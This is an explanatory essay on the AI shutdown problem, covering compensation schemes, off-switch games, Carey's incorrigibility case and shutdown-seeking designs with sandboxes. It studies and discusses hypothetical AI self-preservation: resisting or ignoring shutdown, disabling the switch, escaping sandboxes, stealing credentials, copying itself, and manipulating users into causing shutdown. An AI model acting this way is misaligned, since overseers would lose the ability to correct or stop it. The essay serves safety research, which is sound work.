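Compensating an agent for the value it loses when it is shut down removes its reason to jam the shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues found that this has strange side effects. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the compensation raises its score after tails to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it would have a reason to arrange its own shutdown after any bad news.

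The compensation also gives the agent no reason to make the systems it builds respond to the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button takes extra work. The agent won't do that work, however little it is, because the compensation exactly makes up for the loss if the machines keep running and the shutdown goes badly. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but they considered this problem harder because it follows from the compensation itself.

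They also assumed that someone had already defined "shut down", which they considered unrealistic. Defining it raises the old problem of choosing a safe state. On the building site, the agent could stop every crane immediately and endanger people nearby, or keep running for days to take the building apart safely.

Later work suggests that a better formula for the compensation won't be enough. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single score can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a class of problems that includes tampering with its own rewards. It proposes several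 scores in strict order of priority, ranking the safety scores above the task score. This resembles a trip taking priority over the steam supply, although developers would still have to get a real system to follow the order.

### Leaving the switch to a person

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot instead tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

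Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Its three options are worth:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting a well-informed person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The last option is best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. If the person presses the switch, that is evidence that the action was bad, so a robot with this goal has no reason to prevent the press.

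The result depends on the person's judgement. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, letting them decide is worth 6 − 14*e* in the numerical example, which is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent. A robot that is more confident that the action is good will tolerate fewer mistakes.

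| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value if a perfect judge decides | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that was 95 per cent sure would do slightly better to ignore a person with the one-in-ten error rate that HSE assumes.

Designers could make the robot less certain about what the person wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related trade-off. If a person makes mistakes, an agent with a good model of what they want can get better results than one that follows their instructions literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information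 in their model. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get the information, and then make the decision itself.

An AI system may not accept shutdown, even by a perfectly rational person, if it has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

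| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should allow code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which gives an average of +1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to +1.75. The person would have refused some working code because they couldn't tell it from broken code. Garber and colleagues found that telling the person more, a natural remedy, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

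A mistake in the robot's goal is probably a more serious problem, since people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. A risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, but the faulty robot values the bad outcome at +54. It treats that figure as certain, so it carries on when the person tells it to shut down. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and loses the person 2.5 points on average, more than the robot could gain by working properly.

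Carey then adds a shutdown command that the robot must obey regardless of what it calculates. The person can now ask for a safe action worth 1 point and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot can find a route that never passes the point where the command works, the loss returns.

### Shutdown as a safety valve

Conitzer proposes giving an AI system shutdown as its main goal, making that goal hard to reach, and giving the system a useful task as its second-best goal. If the system is too weak to reach the shutdown button, it does the task. If it is more capable than expected, it reaches the button and stops. A safety valve on a steam vessel works in a similar way, since the rising pressure itself pushes the valve open.

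Earlier work showed that shifting an agent's rewards can reverse its preference about shutdown. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study an idealised agent for which termination always counts as a reward of 0. If its other rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids termination. Subtracting 1 from all of them turns a reward of 0.8 into −0.2, and the agent then prefers to stop. They suggest using this preference as a tripwire, but warn that real systems may behave differently and that an agent that seeks its own termination is itself a risk.

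In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown an AI system's only final goal. Developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a code, and the system could earn access to the button by doing useful work. If the system learned to break codes, it would use that ability to open the safe and shut itself down. They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. For example, developers could define shutdown as the system's computing use falling below some level.

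Conitzer's version puts one *sandbox*, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach, inside another, with the shutdown button between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but the inner one only strong enough that an escape would worry them. They might also publish a web page that shuts the system down after a single visit. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its main goal at once, and would have no reason to do anything else online.

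Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers using this method would never build a dangerous system. Escaping the inner sandbox must require a less powerful system than any dangerous ability does. Developers must test a system that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems.

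A valve that opens at 12 bar protects a 15-bar vessel for much the same reasons. The pressure has to pass 12 bar before it reaches 15, and nobody tightens the valve each time it opens. Neither condition is as certain to hold for AI. A new model could be much more capable than the last one, and developers whose model kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped.

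Conitzer also worries about what a system might do before it shuts down. It could make major changes to the world so that its shutdown plan couldn't fail, or create other AI systems to check that it had shut down. If earlier training had taught it to complete every objective, it might delay shutting down until it had finished its second-best task. Developers could tell it to stop quickly and with little effect on anything else, but "little effect" is hard to define precisely.

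Goldstein and Robinson are more optimistic. An AI told to make 1,000 paperclips could keep counting them forever to be sure it had succeeded, but an AI whose goal is to shut down can't keep checking once it has done so. They also argue that trying to overpower people first would be less reliable than pressing the button, since people might notice and intervene. That argument is persuasive when the AI can easily press the button, but their proposal depends on making the button hard to reach.

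Soares and colleagues had already objected that a system with the goal of being shut down would manipulate people into switching it off. It might produce disturbing pictures when its users had asked for cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, leaving the system running with too little computing power to do much, so doing the task would be a better way to reach its goal. They add that each failure would teach developers how to design better barriers.

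A system could also work well for years and then find a way to reach its shutdown button after people had come to depend on it. Conitzer suggests using barriers that a system will either get past immediately or never get past.

### A short goal in a large model

The goal "shut down if you can" is about as short as the rule "open the contactor above 10 bar", but the mechanism that carries it out is as complicated as the whole model. An engineer can check the vessel's relays completely, but developers can't check a trained model this way. They express the goal as a reward or an instruction, and training adjusts billions of weights until the model behaves as they intended in the cases they try. Nobody can yet inspect the weights and confirm that the model will pursue the goal in every other case, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of those cases.

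A model might also learn a goal that is close to the intended one but different. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of a system that developers reward for pressing a shutdown button. It could learn to value the pressing itself, disconnect the button and go on pressing it. Conitzer points out that even a clear written instruction is only one influence on a language model's output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions.

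The other two proposals have the same weakness. Compensation works only if the agent follows the formula, and the off-switch result requires the agent to have correct beliefs about anything that might matter to the person. Carey argues that the approximations needed to build such a system would leave plenty of room for mistakes. He would rather rely on one small verified module than on all of a system's beliefs and values.

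A trained goal also isn't independent of the failures it is supposed to protect against, because a single flaw in training could both make a model harmful and make it ignore shutdown commands. The Therac-25 had the same weakness. HSE gives an ordinary controller no credit as a safeguard, and a safety case should probably treat a trained goal the same way.

The best reply is that an external stop also depends on the system not working against it. Armstrong describes a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of trouble. To prevent this, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thinks would be only slightly harder for a vastly intelligent AI. A company that stops a model by refusing its requests relies on the model not stealing credentials, copying itself to other computers or persuading an employee to leave it running. Checking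 the rule that refuses requests won't rule out any of these.

Engineers can list the routes a model might take around an external stop, close many of them and test whether they stay closed, but they have no comparable way to check a goal in a model's weights. However, a more capable model is likely to find routes that aren't on the list, and whether it has a reason to look for them would then matter a great deal. Training a model to accept shutdown therefore seems worthwhile as an addition to an external stop, as long as nobody weakens the stop because of it.
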